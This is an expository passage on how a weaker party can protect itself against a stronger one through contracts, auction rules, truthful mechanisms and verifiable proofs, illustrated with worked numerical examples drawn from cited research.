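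She must also be right about what the assets are worth. Suppose the premises are contaminated, so that they are worth 20 to her, not 60. The share she took is then worth about 17 and the one she left about 43, so she has 28 per cent of the total but believes she has half. If she can value each share to within 5 points, she ends up at most 5 points short of half. But a divider who understands the assets better can arrange the shares so that her largest mistakes count against her.

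Business partners use a version of divide and choose, called a Texas Shootout, in which one owner names a price and the other must buy or sell at that price. Suppose a man and a woman each own half of a business, and each half is worth $60,000 or $100,000, but only he knows which. If she has to name the price and says $80,000, he buys her half when it is worth $100,000 and sells her his when it is worth $60,000. She loses $20,000 either way. Brooks, Landeo and Spier (2010) report in *Trigger Happy or Gun Shy?* that such clauses are common but owners rarely trigger them. In their model, unequal information leads owners to make simple offers to buy or to sell instead.

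### Paying a share of the output

Suppose the homeowner now owns her solar panels and hires the contractor to run them. She knows only one of the methods he could use, an ordinary one that produces electricity worth $100 a month on average and costs him $16 in effort. *Robustness and Linear Contracts* (Carroll, 2015) works out which contract gives her the most in the worst case, whatever other methods he might have.

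One candidate is a linear contract, which pays him a fixed share of the output. Call his share a, the average output of the known method y and its cost c. Her guarantee follows in three steps:

- The known method would earn him ay − c after costs, so he will use another method only if it earns him at least as much.
- Costs cannot be negative, so whatever he does, his expected pay before costs is at least ay − c.
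- For every dollar he receives, she keeps (1 − a)/a dollars. She therefore expects at least (1 − a)/a × (ay − c), which equals (1 − a)(y − c/a).

Her guarantee is highest when his share is √(c/y), and it is then (√y − √c)². With y = 100 and c = 16, she should give him 40 per cent, which guarantees her $36 a month on average. If she gave him only 17 per cent, the known method would earn him $1 after costs, so he would switch to almost any other method that paid, and her guarantee would be less than $5. At 90 per cent he would be well motivated, but she would keep so little that her guarantee would be about $8.

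The worst case can occur. If he finds a method that costs him nothing and produces slightly more than $60, he will prefer it, because it earns him a few cents more than the $24 he clears with the known method. She then gets about $36 instead of $60.

Other contracts can look better for her but protect her less. Suppose the known method produces either $50 or $150, with equal chances. She could pay him a $70 bonus only when output reaches $150. If he used the known method, he would expect $35 and she would expect to keep $65, which is $5 more than under the linear contract. But he may also have a gamble that costs him nothing and produces $150 slightly more than 27 per cent of the time and otherwise nothing. He would prefer the gamble, and she would get about $22 on average.

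Carroll proves that no single contract guarantees the client more than the best linear one. Any contract can be drawn as a curve showing the contractor's pay at each level of output. The contractor may have a method that produces any mixture of outputs, so his average output and average pay can fall anywhere in the region enclosed by the curve and the straight lines between its points. The client's worst case is a point on the edge of this region. Carroll replaces the curve with a straight line that touches the region at that point and never passes below it. The new contract pays the contractor at least as much at every level of output, so he can secure at least as much as before. The line also ties the client's earnings to his, so her guarantee cannot fall. If the line includes a fixed payment, she can drop it without changing his incentives.

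Letting the agent choose from a menu of contracts does not raise the principal's worst-case payoff, but drawing the contract at random can. Kambhampati (2022), in *Randomization is Optimal in the Robust Principal-Agent Problem*, proves that a random choice among linear contracts raises her guarantee whenever the best single contract gives the agent a positive share. This assumes that she accepts a guarantee on her average payoff over the possible draws, since she may still draw a share that turns out badly.

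The contractor will often propose the terms. If he asks for 70 per cent, she can put that share into the formula and find that it guarantees her about $23. She can sign if that is more than she would get without him. She needs to know only one thing that he can do and what it costs. She still cannot work out how they have divided the surplus, because the electricity meter does not record his costs.

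The guarantee depends on the meter, though. If the contractor can divert power before it reaches the meter, he can profit without sharing the gain with her. In Carroll's model, she can allow for this by adding the most he could take to the cost of the known method. If he could gain $20 a month by diverting power, she should treat the cost as $36. The best share for her to offer him then rises to 60 per cent, and her guarantee falls to $16. If he could gain $84 or more, no contract guarantees her anything. Linear contracts are also of little use for credence goods, such as a repair that may not have been needed, because the client cannot measure what the work was worth.

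Carroll also assumes that the contractor can never end up paying her. If he has money, she can do much better by selling him the right to a month's electricity for $84. He can afford that price even with the known method, and she gets the whole surplus from that method without needing a meter. So a weaker party who doubts her ability to measure the results may prefer cash in advance, if she knows roughly what the output is worth and can refuse to sell for less.

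### Portfolios in which bad loans cannot cluster

In the model of Arora and colleagues, a bank can hide lemons because it decides which loans go together and buyers have no fast way to tell whether the grouping is rigged. Zuckerman's *Certifiably Pseudorandom Financial Derivatives* (2019) instead requires the bank to follow a published plan that lists, by number, which loans go into each product. Buyers can easily check that the portfolio matches the plan. The bank still decides which loan gets which number, but no numbering lets it pack many lemons into a few products.

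Such a plan is an expander graph when drawn as a diagram with a line from each loan to every product that contains it. In an expander, any small group of loans reaches almost as many different products as it could. Suppose that each loan goes into 10 products and 100 of the loans are lemons, so that the lemons fill 1,000 places. If the bank could choose the plan, it could put all the lemons into the same 100 products, with 10 in each. Suppose instead that under the plan any 100 loans reach at least 900 different products. Then at most 100 places are left for extra lemons in products that already have one. At most 100 products can therefore contain more than one lemon, and at least 800 must contain exactly one, wherever the bank puts the lemons.

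Zuckerman turns this into a limit on the buyers' losses. He studies tranches, which are slices of a product's income. One tranche might receive the first $85,000 that the borrowers pay, and the next tranche the following $10,000. If a lemon is worth $1,000 less than a good loan on average, adding one to a product reduces the expected value of any tranche by at most $1,000. When the bank moves its lemons from one set of numbers to another, most of the products with a single lemon cancel out in the comparison, so only the few places where lemons overlap can make a difference. In the example, the total value of a given tranche across all the products changes by at most $200,000, compared with $1 million without the plan.

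The proof relies on each tranche paying out gradually as more money comes in. A product that pays all or nothing can lose far more than $1,000 in expected value from one extra lemon, so the proof does not apply to it.

Most graphs are good expanders, so a plan drawn at random would probably be one. But nobody knows a fast way to certify that a particular random graph is a good expander, for much the same reason that nobody knows how to find the bank's trap. Zuckerman instead uses graphs that mathematicians have built step by step, with a proof that every small group of loans spreads out. He finds fault with two simpler ways to make the seller pool at random. If the seller had to derive its plan from a cryptographic function of the current time, it could try many different times, or different names for the loans, until it found a profitable result. Deriving the plan from the digits of π would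 leave the seller less freedom, but nobody has proved that the digits spread the loans well.

At first, Zuckerman tried extractors, which use a few truly random bits to turn weakly random data into almost perfectly random data. An extractor corresponds to a graph in which any large enough group of inputs spreads almost evenly over the outputs. Assigning loans to products with such a graph would keep any small set of products from collecting far more than its share of lemons. He then found that expanders gave stronger results with a simpler proof, but they work only if each loan goes into fairly few products. He suggests that extractors might be the right tool when each loan goes into many, though he leaves open whether they would give good bounds.

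The plan limits only the damage from where the bank puts its lemons, and buyers still bear the cost of the lemons themselves. If every loan in the portfolio is a lemon, moving them around changes nothing, so the portfolio passes perfectly even though it may be worthless. Buyers therefore need a reasonable estimate of how many lemons there are, which lets them price the portfolio almost as if the bank had placed the lemons honestly.

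Zuckerman's model is more realistic than the original in that it allows a common cause, such as a housing slump, to affect all the loans together. But it has only two types of loan, and it does not cover products made out of other products, which had the highest hidden costs in the model of Arora and colleagues. A more practical obstacle is that, for protection against 100 lemons, the formulas for his main construction improve on having no plan only when there are many billions of products. Smaller plans that work must exist, since most graphs are good expanders, but someone would have to find one and prove that it works.

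A regulator could require such a plan, or an honest seller could adopt one to attract buyers.

### Refusing some unfair offers at random

A guaranteed minimum still lets the stronger side keep everything above it. In *Ultimatum Game*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2016) describes a way to make proposing an uneven split unprofitable. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide $10 and a second player accepts or refuses. If the second player refuses, neither gets anything.

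If a responder accepts any split of $10, a proposer who can predict this has an incentive to offer her only $1. Refusing everything below $5 removes that incentive, but she then gets nothing from an honest proposer who thinks her fair share is $4.99. Yudkowsky's rule is to accept every offer she considers fair and to refuse worse ones just often enough that the proposer does not profit from them. If $5 is fair and he wants to keep $6, she accepts with probability slightly below 5/6. He then expects slightly less than $5, so he would have done better to offer an even split. If he wants to keep $9, she accepts with probability slightly below 5/9.

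Yudkowsky compares the rule with published results on how often people accept:

| Offer to the responder | Acceptance under the rule | Acceptance by people | What the proposer can expect from people |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | 100% | 96% | $4.80 |
| $4 | 83% | 79% | $4.74 |
| $3 | 71% | 45% | $3.15 |
| $2 | 62% | 27% | $2.16 |
| $1 | 55% | 20% | $1.80 |

People punish low offers much more than the rule requires. Yudkowsky suggests that this could make sense if some responders are known to accept low offers, since a proposer might otherwise make one in the hope of meeting such a responder.

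Under this rule, the responder rejects unfair offers only as often as she must to stop the proposer from profiting by them. A reader commenting on *how to give in to threats without incentivizing them* proposes accepting with a probability equal to the share on offer, so that the responder would accept $4 out of $10 only 40 per cent of the time. This also makes $5 the proposer's best offer, but both sides would lose the deal far more often when they disagreed about what was fair. If they agree, the responder does just as well by refusing anything unfair.

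Sometimes she can accept a smaller deal instead of risking no deal, and then she doesn't need to randomise. Yudkowsky's original post, *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation*, gives an example in which full cooperation gives each side 12 and no deal gives each side 8. The other side insists that 11 for her and 13 for him would be fair. She should refuse that, because he would profit from his view of fairness. She can accept a smaller deal that gives her 10 and him 11, because he then gets less than the 12 he would get from the division she considers fair.

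The rule does not strictly guarantee her anything. If a proposer ignores it and offers $4, she gets about $3.30 on average, which is less than if she had simply accepted. The rule protects her only if the proposer predicts what she will do, cares about the result, and believes that she will really refuse when the roll requires it, even though accepting would then leave her better off. In *Probabilistic Negotiation*, an employee describes giving his boss a schedule before a performance review. He would certainly stay if he got the top rating, but there was a 90 per cent chance he would stay after an average one, and a 50 per cent chance if the company put him on an improvement plan. He got an average rating, rolled a ten-sided die in private and stayed. He had offered to commit in advance to the source of the random number so that the boss could check it. They didn't think that was necessary,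 though a stronger side with more at stake might well insist on it.

The stronger side might also commit first, announcing that it has already fixed its offer at $2 and cannot change it. Under the rule, the weaker side treats this offer like any other and accepts it slightly less than 5/8 of the time, so the stronger side gains nothing by committing. But a commenter on *how to give in to threats without incentivizing them* objects that the two sides are in the same position, since each would like the other to adapt. Yudkowsky acknowledges that nobody has derived the rule from a formal theory of rational choice.

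The rule is also weaker if he can make another offer after a refusal. Suppose he offers her $1, she accepts half the time, and after a refusal he offers $5, which she always accepts. He then averages $7. To prevent this, she would have to reject his later offers too, even if he had an innocent reason for improving them. He could also make the same bad offer to other people. If he loses nothing by asking until one accepts, he will eventually keep $9, even if each of them follows the rule perfectly. Yudkowsky warns of the same problem with deals that shrink in his original post. Selling him half as much at an unfairly low price does not deter him if he can buy the other half from someone else on the same terms.

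The rule is hardest to use when she doesn't know how much he stands to gain. Suppose he offers her $5 out of what he says is $10, but the deal is worth $20. She thinks the split is even and accepts, and he keeps $15. If she had known the true value, she would have considered $10 fair and accepted $5 with a probability slightly below two thirds. If she instead suspects that a $10 deal is worth $20, she will refuse an even offer more than a third of the time. The stronger side usually knows his own gain better than she does and has good reason to understate it. *how to give in to threats without incentivizing them* advises never giving in to a threat from someone whose payoffs are completely unknown. If the weaker side treated ordinary offers the same way, she would have to refuse every deal whose value to the other side she couldn't estimate, including deals that would leave her much better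 off.

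## Negotiation rules simple enough to verify

In the Adjusted Winner example, one partner gained at the other's expense by lying about his values. A mechanism is truthful if no one can gain by misreporting their preferences. Under such a mechanism, a weaker party doesn't have to guess how the other side will lie or wonder whether she should lie too, but she needs some reason to believe that the mechanism is truthful.

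Suppose three people live along a road at kilometres 2, 4 and 9, and each wants a new bus stop as close to home as possible. They report where they live, and a rule uses the reports to choose the location. If the rule takes the average, honest reports put the stop at 5. The person at 9 can move it to 8 by claiming to live at 18, and she then walks one kilometre instead of four.

If the rule takes the median (the middle report), honest reports put the stop at 4, and it stays there whether she reports 9 or 18. She can move it only by reporting a number below 4, which takes it further from her. The person at 2 can likewise only move it further from himself, and the person at 4 already has it at his door, so no one gains by lying.

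She can follow that argument herself, which is safer than taking the organiser's word. *Designing Simple Mechanisms* (Li, 2024) describes two false assurances. The programme that assigns American medical graduates to hospitals once told applicants that honest rankings were in their interest when they were not, and Google made a similar claim about its early advertising auctions. Li thinks both were genuine mistakes, but notes that a designer can sometimes profit from rules that confuse people.

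### Rules that a computer can check

A rule could be any computer program, and checking whether an arbitrary program is truthful, meaning that no one can gain by lying to it, can be impossible in principle. Brânzei and Procaccia (2014), in *Verifiably Truthful Mechanisms*, therefore propose three steps: fix a format for the rules, find a fast way to check any rule in that format, and work out how much people lose by using only rules short enough to check. They try this on placing one facility on a line.

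In their format, a rule is a decision tree. Each branching point compares two people's reports, and each end point, or leaf, places the facility at a weighted average of the reports. The plain average and a dictatorship, which always uses the same person's report, make no comparisons, so each needs only one leaf. The median of three reports needs five branching points and six leaves. For example, if the first report is at least as large as the second and the second is at least as large as the third, the tree leads to a leaf that returns the second.

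To check a tree, the computer takes one person and two leaves at a time. It searches for true locations that lead to the first leaf and a lie by that person alone that leads to the second leaf and brings the facility closer to her. These conditions are all linear inequalities, so the search is a linear program, a kind of problem that computers solve quickly.

Checking the median of three takes 432 such programs, because there are three people who could lie, 36 ways to pick a first and a second leaf, and four combinations of which side of the liar the facility is on before and after the lie. None has a solution, which proves that no one can gain by lying under the median rule, wherever the three people are. For the average, the search finds a lie that benefits the person telling it, and anyone can confirm this with a little arithmetic.

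The checker has to read the whole tree. To prove this, Brânzei and Procaccia start with a tree in which every leaf returns the first person's report. This rule is a dictatorship, so nobody can gain by lying. Changing one leaf to return the average lets a person whose case leads there gain by exaggerating, and a checker that skipped that leaf would miss the change. Random sampling doesn't help much. If one leaf in a million is bad and the weaker party reads a thousand at random, she misses it 99.9 per cent of the time.

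### What a short rule costs

A short rule may choose a worse location. Brânzei and Procaccia mainly judge a location by its total distance from the people it serves. The median minimises this total, which is 7 kilometres in the example, against 8 for the average. But the median's tree grows very quickly with the number of people, because finding the middle report requires looking at all of them, and each comparison covers only two. With 101 people, every path needs at least 50 comparisons, so the tree has more than a quadrillion leaves.

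Without randomness, even the best truthful tree of size polynomial in the number of people, n, can produce a total distance that exceeds the minimum by a factor of order n/log n, because some path through the tree takes input from only about log n people.

For example, a town of 1,000 might put the stop at the median location of eleven named residents. If those eleven live at one end of the road and the other 989 live at the opposite end, the stop goes next to the eleven. Then 989 people travel the length of the road, whereas only eleven would if the stop were at the opposite end, so the total distance is about 90 times the minimum. The factor would be larger in a larger town.

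Choosing the residents by lottery removes almost all of this loss. Brânzei and Procaccia prove that a randomized tree of polynomial size can keep the expected total distance within any chosen small percentage of the minimum, such as 5 per cent. The rule is truthful whatever the draw, because every draw leads to the median of some group. The same tree works for every group, so the weaker party has to check it only once.

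The 1 + e bound is far from practical. For a 5 per cent margin, the formulas in the proof give a tree whose size is technically polynomial in n, but with an exponent of more than 16 million. Cruder rules are more practical. The median of three residents chosen at random keeps the expected total within about 32 per cent of the minimum, wherever people live, and needs only the six-leaf tree. With eleven residents, the margin falls to about 13 per cent. However, the residents have to be sure that the organiser cannot repeat the lottery until he likes the result.

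Brânzei and Procaccia believe the same approach would work for many other problems, but they leave open whether it works for more complicated ones, such as auctions of several items at once.

### Rules that a person can check without working through cases

A computer check helps only someone who trusts the computer. In *Obviously Strategy-Proof Mechanisms*, Li (2017) defines a kind of rule that people can check with much less reasoning. A strategy is obviously dominant if, at any point where a player might first depart from it, the worst outcome she could get by following it is at least as good as the best she could get by departing. A mechanism is obviously strategy-proof if every player has such a strategy.

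A sealed second-price auction does not qualify. Everyone submits one private bid, and the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. If an item is worth $40 to a bidder, she might bid $50, win it for $5 and gain $35, while if she bids $40, she might win nothing. Comparing the best case of bidding $50 with the worst case of bidding $40 doesn't rule out the higher bid.

To see that $40 is best, she has to consider the highest rival bid case by case. If it is below $40, bids of $40 and $50 both win at the same price. If it is between $40 and $50, only the $50 bid wins, and she pays more than the item is worth to her. If it is above $50, both bids lose.

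In an ascending auction, the price rises until only one bidder is left. Suppose the item is worth $40 to a bidder and the price has reached $30. If she stays in and plans to leave at $40, at worst she gains nothing, which is also what she gets by leaving now. Once the price passes $40, she gains nothing by leaving, and if she stays she can only break even or lose money. She can therefore see what to do at every price without thinking about the other bidders.

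Li proves that a strategy is obviously dominant exactly when a person can recognise it as best from a partial description of the rules. The person needs to know which outcomes might follow each of their choices, but not how those outcomes depend on what others do.

Simple rules matter when the other side's calculations are far beyond the less capable party. In 2017 the US Federal Communications Commission completed a sale of radio spectrum that included an auction to buy broadcast rights back from television stations. To work out which stations could share a channel, its software had to handle up to 3,000 stations and 2.7 million possible conflicts, and most stations lacked the computing power to check the results. But each station just received a series of falling offers to buy its rights.

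Suppose staying on the air is worth $10 million to a station and the current offer is $15 million. If the station stays in the auction, it either sells for $15 million or receives a lower offer that it can refuse, so it cannot lose by continuing. It should leave the auction once the offer falls below $10 million. The station can be sure it will never sell at a loss, although it can't tell whether the software reduced its offers more than necessary.

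An obviously dominant strategy can still be hard to find. In a chess position where White can force a win, the winning strategy is obviously dominant, because its worst outcome is a win and no other strategy can do better. But White may have to plan many moves ahead to find it. A stronger party could therefore propose rules that meet Li's definition but are still too hard for the weaker party to play well. In his 2024 overview, Li describes Pycia and Troyan's stricter standard, which also limits how far ahead a player must plan. The ascending auction meets this standard because, at each price, a bidder only has to compare leaving now with staying for one more step.

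Zhang (2026), in *Recognizing Dominance through Local Improvement*, suggests that people can also recognise a truthful rule by comparing neighbouring choices. In the sealed auction, raising a bid from $40 to $41 changes the result only if the highest rival bid lies between the two, and then the bidder pays more than the item is worth to her. The same holds for each further dollar, while each dollar she drops below $40 can only make her miss a bargain. She can therefore reach $40 from any starting bid by comparing bids one dollar apart. In laboratory experiments, however, bidders make more mistakes in sealed auctions than in ascending ones.

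### Showing each person a menu

*Stable Matching Mechanisms are Not Obviously Strategy-Proof* (2015) points out that whether a rule is obviously strategy-proof depends on how the organiser runs it. With honest bidders, the sealed second-price auction and the ascending auction give essentially the same result, but only the ascending auction is obviously strategy-proof. Some useful rules, including the median, are not obviously strategy-proof however they are run.

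*Strategyproofness-Exposing Mechanism Descriptions* (Gonczarowski, Heffetz and Thomas, 2022) changes the explanation of a procedure instead of the procedure itself. Its menu descriptions have two steps. The first uses only the other people's reports to work out which outcomes a person could get, and the second gives her the one she reported liking best.

For the person at kilometre 9, the other reports are 2 and 4, so her menu is every point from 2 to 4. She gets the point on the menu closest to the location she reports, so reporting 9 gets her 4. Her report cannot change the menu, and an honest report gets her the best point on it, so she has no reason to lie. In the sealed auction, the menu has two options: win and pay the highest rival bid, or get nothing and pay nothing.

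Every truthful mechanism has a menu description, because the organiser can always find a person's menu by running the rule on each report that person might make. This is a clumsy way to explain a complicated rule, so Gonczarowski and colleagues found a simpler way to describe the menu for deferred acceptance, the procedure used to match doctors to hospitals. When each hospital has one post, the organiser first runs the procedure without the applicant and with the hospitals making the offers. The applicant's menu is every hospital that ranks her above the doctor it got in that run, and she receives the one she ranked highest.

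This explanation makes it easy to see that honesty is safe, but hard to see why two applicants never receive the same post. The usual explanation makes the second point easy to see and the first one hard. Gonczarowski and colleagues prove that, in a precise sense, no small change to the usual explanation would reveal the menu.

A contractor who has to price several options before he knows which one the homeowner wants is offering her a menu. She can honestly choose the option she prefers, because her choice can't affect the prices. But if the menu depends on other people's reports, she has to trust whoever collects them.

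### When the organiser departs from the rules

Suppose a bidder wins a sealed second-price auction with a bid of $40, and the next-highest bid was $25. The auctioneer can claim it was $39 and overcharge her by $14. She cannot detect this, because an honest auction could have produced the same bill.

Akbarpour and Li (2020), in *Credible Auctions*, call a departure from the rules safe if everything that each participant sees has an innocent explanation. A mechanism is credible if the organiser does at least as well on average by following the rules as by any safe departure. Akbarpour and Li assume that the organiser communicates with each participant privately. A broker who carries a seller's price to a buyer has the same opportunity to cheat, since he can quote the buyer a higher price and keep the difference.

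"Credible Auctions: A Trilemma" proves that an auction designed to earn the seller as much as possible can have any two of these properties, but not all three: sealed bids, truthfulness and credibility. The proof assumes that only the winner pays and that the bidders' values are independent draws from the same distribution.

| Auction | Sealed bids | Truthful | Credible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second-price | yes | yes | no |
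| First-price (the winner pays her own bid) | yes | no | yes |
| Ascending | no | yes | yes |

A first-price auction is credible because the winner pays her own bid, so the auctioneer can't raise the price by exaggerating the second-highest bid. But a bidder who values the item at $40 has to bid less than that to gain anything, and her best bid depends on what her rivals will bid. A party that reasons better about the rivals therefore has an advantage.

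In the ascending auction, the auctioneer can invent rival bids, but he risks losing the sale. Suppose each bidder's value is equally likely to be any amount from $0 to $100, the item is worth nothing to the seller, and the last rival leaves at $60. The auctioneer can sell for $60 now. If he invents bids until the price reaches $70, the remaining bidder has a one in four chance of leaving first, so the expected revenue is only $52.50. Inventing bids would raise expected revenue at prices below $50, but the revenue-maximising auction already sets a public minimum price of $50.

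This protection is weaker against an organiser who reasons much better than the bidder. The model assumes he knows only how values are distributed. If he can work out that she would pay up to $90, he can invent bids up to $89 with little risk. She still never pays more than the item is worth to her, because she can leave at any price. She can check that promise alone, even if every other bidder is fictitious. Li proves that an organiser using only promises of this kind can achieve exactly the outcomes that obviously strategy-proof mechanisms can.

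*Dynamic Threats to Credible Auctions* (Banchio, Skrzypacz and Yang, 2025) shows that the first-price auction also loses its credibility if the seller privately knows what the item costs him. His best minimum price depends on that cost, so bidders cannot tell whether a given minimum is the right one. He can look at the early bids before deciding which minimum to show the last bidder. The ascending auction can still be credible in this case.

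Publishing more information makes cheating harder. If all bidders announce their bids publicly at once, the auctioneer cannot misreport them. *Credibility Trilemma in Polymatroidal Service Markets* (2026) describes later work on deferred-revelation auctions, which can have all three properties under certain conditions on the bidders' values. In these auctions, bidders publish their bids in a locked cryptographic form and open them later, so an auctioneer who cannot break the cryptography cannot read them before inventing a bid of his own.

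### Truthful rules can favour one side

A rule can be truthful, easy to check and faithfully run, and still give one side most of what it wants. A dictatorship is truthful, for example. *Preference Restrictions in Computational Social Choice* (2022) notes that always choosing the leftmost report is truthful too. This rule would put the bus stop at kilometre 2.

This can happen even when the rule treats everyone's report alike. *New Characterizations of Strategy-Proofness under Single-Peakedness* (2021) restates a theorem by Hervé Moulin that every truthful rule of this kind on a line takes the median of people's reports and some fixed extra votes. Whoever writes the rule decides where the extra votes go. If he adds two at kilometre 10, the five votes are 2, 4, 9, 10 and 10, and the stop goes to 9. No one can gain by lying, and swapping the three residents' reports wouldn't change the result,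 but the person at 9 gets the stop at her door.

A sale between two people raises the same difficulty. Suppose the television is worth $100 to the buyer and $50 to the seller, and they each name a price and split the difference. Either can gain by misstating what it is worth to them. Each then has to guess what the other will say, which depends on the other's guess about them, and the stronger side will usually guess better.

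In his overview, Li describes a result by Börgers and a different Li about trading rules that avoid such chains of guesses. Under every such rule, one party names a price from a permitted list or declines to trade, and the other accepts or refuses. A buyer who only has to respond can easily see that she should accept any price below $100. But a seller who has worked out that the television is worth $100 to her will ask for $99, leaving the buyer $1 of the $50 surplus.

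She might do better if the list contained only one price, fixed before either of them spoke. At $75, each would gain $25, and neither would have to guess. The fixed price would sometimes prevent a good sale, such as when the seller would accept no less than $80. Whoever chose the price would also decide how the gain was split, and the buyer still could not tell whether the split was even.

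## Proofs supplied by the stronger side

A weaker party who cannot follow the consequences of a contract can ask the stronger side to work them out and provide a proof. She can accept a proof from someone she distrusts because its correctness doesn't depend on who wrote it. But kinds of proof differ in how much work she must do and what she must assume about the other side.

### Prices as a certificate

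Suppose two partners, A and B, are closing a firm and will each take one of two items, x and y. A values x at 8 and y at 6, while B values them at 7 and 3. An adviser with a powerful computer proposes that A take y and B take x, for a total value of 13, and says that no other assignment is worth more. He supplies four numbers as proof: a price of 3 for x, a price of 0 for y, a gain of 6 for A and a gain of 4 for B.

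To check the proof, the partners confirm that nobody could gain more than the stated amount at those prices. A could gain 8 − 3 = 5 from x or 6 − 0 = 6 from y. B could gain 4 from x or 3 from y. So an item is never worth more to a person than its price plus that person's stated gain. If each person takes one item, the total value is therefore at most the two prices plus the two gains, or 3 + 0 + 6 + 4 = 13. The proposed assignment reaches 13, so no other assignment has a higher total value.

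With two people, it would be quicker to try both assignments. With 100 people and 100 items, the number of possible assignments has 158 digits, but the certificate has only 200 numbers and takes 10,000 comparisons to check. The certificate comes from linear-programming duality. A linear program maximises a total subject to linear limits, and its "dual" program finds the lowest upper bound on that total. For assignments like this one, the two answers are always equal, so an honest adviser can always find suitable prices.

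When people want combinations of items, a certificate may not be able to prove that an allocation is the best one. Suppose three people would each pay 2 for a different pair out of three items, and nothing for a single item. Any two pairs overlap, so only one person can be satisfied and the best total is 2. But the prices and gains in a valid certificate always add up to at least 3, so the certificate can't rule out a better allocation that the adviser missed.

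The certificate proves that the total is maximal, but not that its division is fair. If the adviser owned both items and charged 7 for x and 5 for y, A would gain 1 and B would gain nothing. Those numbers also add up to 13 and prove the same claim, although the adviser keeps 12. The proof also depends on each person taking only one item, since A would value the pair at 14, and on the partners reporting their values honestly.

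### Questioning a stronger prover

Nobody knows a general way to write a short proof that no combination of events leads to an overcharge. The homeowner can instead use an interactive proof, in which she asks the prover randomly chosen questions. If the claim is false, the prover will almost certainly give an answer she can recognise as wrong. In 1990 Carsten Lund, Lance Fortnow, Howard Karloff and Noam Nisan found an interactive proof for counting problems, which include proving that the number of combinations leading to an overcharge is zero.

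Suppose a contract has two conditions, a and b, each equal to 1 if its event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The homeowner overpays if a happens and b does not. She can write this as a × (1 − b), which equals 1 for that bad combination and 0 for the other three. The number of bad combinations is 1, but the contractor claims it is 0.

- She asks him for a formula in a alone that adds up the overcharges over both values of b. The true formula is simply a. Its values at 0 and 1 add up to 1, which contradicts his claim, so he has to send a false one, such as 1 − 2a.
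- She picks a random number, say 5, and asks him to defend his formula there. His gives −9, and the true one gives 5. Two different straight lines cross at most once, so at most one choice of number would have hidden the lie.
- She asks for a formula in b with a fixed at 5. The true one is 5 × (1 − b), whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 5. His must add up to −9, so it is false too. She picks another random number, say 7, and works out 5 × (1 − 7) = −30 herself. His formula almost certainly gives something else.

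A contract with thirty conditions takes thirty rounds, and she evaluates its formula only once, at the end. The full version keeps the numbers manageable by using remainders after division by a large prime. If she draws from a billion billion numbers and no condition appears more than thirty times in the formula, the chance that a false claim passes her checks is below one in a quadrillion.

She needs to do some arithmetic and choose numbers that the contractor cannot predict. She doesn't need to assume that he is honest or that any problem is too hard for him, so the proof protects her however well he reasons. But he has to add up the overcharges for every combination of conditions. A laptop can do this for thirty conditions, but he may be no more able than she is to do it for a hundred. The contract also has to be written as a formula, which is not possible for a phrase like "reasonable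 efforts".

### Paying for the true answer

Pablo Azar and Silvio Micali introduced rational proofs, in which the weaker side pays the prover by a rule that makes the true answer the most profitable. *Structural Complexity of Rational Interactive Proofs* (2023) describes a version in which the weaker side computes the reward from their exchange, and the prover always sends the message with the highest expected reward.

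Suppose the homeowner asks what fraction of combinations lead to an overcharge. The contractor reports a fraction p. She then picks one combination at random, works out the bill, and pays him $100 × (1 − (p − r)²), where r is 1 if she finds an overcharge and 0 if she doesn't. If the true fraction is 20 per cent, an honest report earns him $84 on average, while a report of zero earns $80. Any false report lowers his average payment by $100 times the square of the error.

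*Rational Proofs with Multiple Provers* (2015) pays two provers to answer questions so hard that a written certificate could be exponentially long. It sets the payments with a rescaled version of Brier's scoring rule, a standard way to reward forecasters. The exchange takes three rounds, and the checker's work grows only in proportion to the length of the question.

The homeowner works out only a single bill, but she has to assume that the contractor cares more about her payment than about anything he gains by lying. If one combination in a billion leads to an overcharge, denying it costs him less than a trillionth of a cent on average, so he will lie if he expects to earn even a cent from the hidden clause. *Structural Complexity of Rational Interactive Proofs* formally defines this difference in reward between the best message and the second best.

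### Proofs about rules that stay hidden

The stronger side may have a legitimate reason to keep its terms secret, for instance because a price would reveal its costs. An intermediary could hold the secret but might leak it. When Goethe left his minimum price for a work with his lawyer and invited a publisher to bid, the lawyer told the publisher the price. *Mechanism Design Without Disclosure* (Canetti, Fiat and Gonczarowski, 2023) replaces the intermediary with zero-knowledge proofs, which convince a checker that a statement is true without revealing anything else.

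Their simplest example is a seller who fixes a hidden price before the buyer says what she would pay. He writes the price in binary and locks each digit separately, using two public numbers, g and h, that neither side chose. He raises g to a secret power to lock a 0, or h to a secret power to lock a 1, and sends only the remainder after dividing the result by a public prime.

Suppose the prime is 23, g is 2 and h is 3. To lock a 0 with the power 7, the seller computes 2⁷ = 128, divides by 23 and sends the remainder, 13. The buyer can't tell whether he locked a 0 or a 1, because locking a 1 with the power 5 gives 3⁵ = 243, which also leaves 13. The seller can later open the lock by revealing the power.

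With a prime this small, he could find both powers and open the lock either way, so he could change the price after hearing her offer. Nobody has published a practical way to find both powers on an ordinary computer when the prime is a suitable one with many hundreds of digits.

If the buyer's offer is at least the seller's price, he unlocks the price and they trade. Otherwise, he uses the locked digits to prove that the price is higher than her offer, and she learns nothing else about it.

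The seller can also prove that hidden rules are truthful. Suppose he sells an item in two halves, each a 50 per cent chance of winning it, and sets a hidden price for each. The buyer reports her value for the whole item. She gets nothing if half her reported value is below the first price, and both halves if half her reported value is at least as high as both prices.

If the prices are $30 and $10, a buyer who values the item at $50 gets nothing if she is honest, but she can get the item for $40 by claiming she values it at $60. Canetti and colleagues show that the rule is truthful exactly when the first price is no higher than the second. The seller can prove that inequality without revealing either price.

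The general theorem covers any mechanism, and any property for which the designer has a formal proof of reasonable length. The buyer needs only ordinary computing power, and the simple examples could run on a smartwatch. She also has to trust the software that does the checking, though independent experts can audit it.

Hiding the terms can hurt the weaker party even when the proof is sound. An employer could prove that a secret pay formula leaves a worker better off than having no job, while concealing that the employer keeps $7 of an $8 surplus. Canetti and colleagues mention that secrecy would also stop workers from comparing their terms. They acknowledge that such a proof is not enough for someone choosing between rival offers, because each offer could be better than none.

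The seller can't change a locked price as long as a certain problem is too hard for him to solve. The general construction can use any one of four assumptions. One is that the RSA encryption problem is hard, which can be true only if factoring is hard. Two others are that problems related to finding the secret powers in the price example are hard, and one of these also assumes that a problem about noisy equations is hard. The fourth is that it is hard to solve large systems of equations whose answers are all slightly wrong, a problem called learning with errors (LWE).

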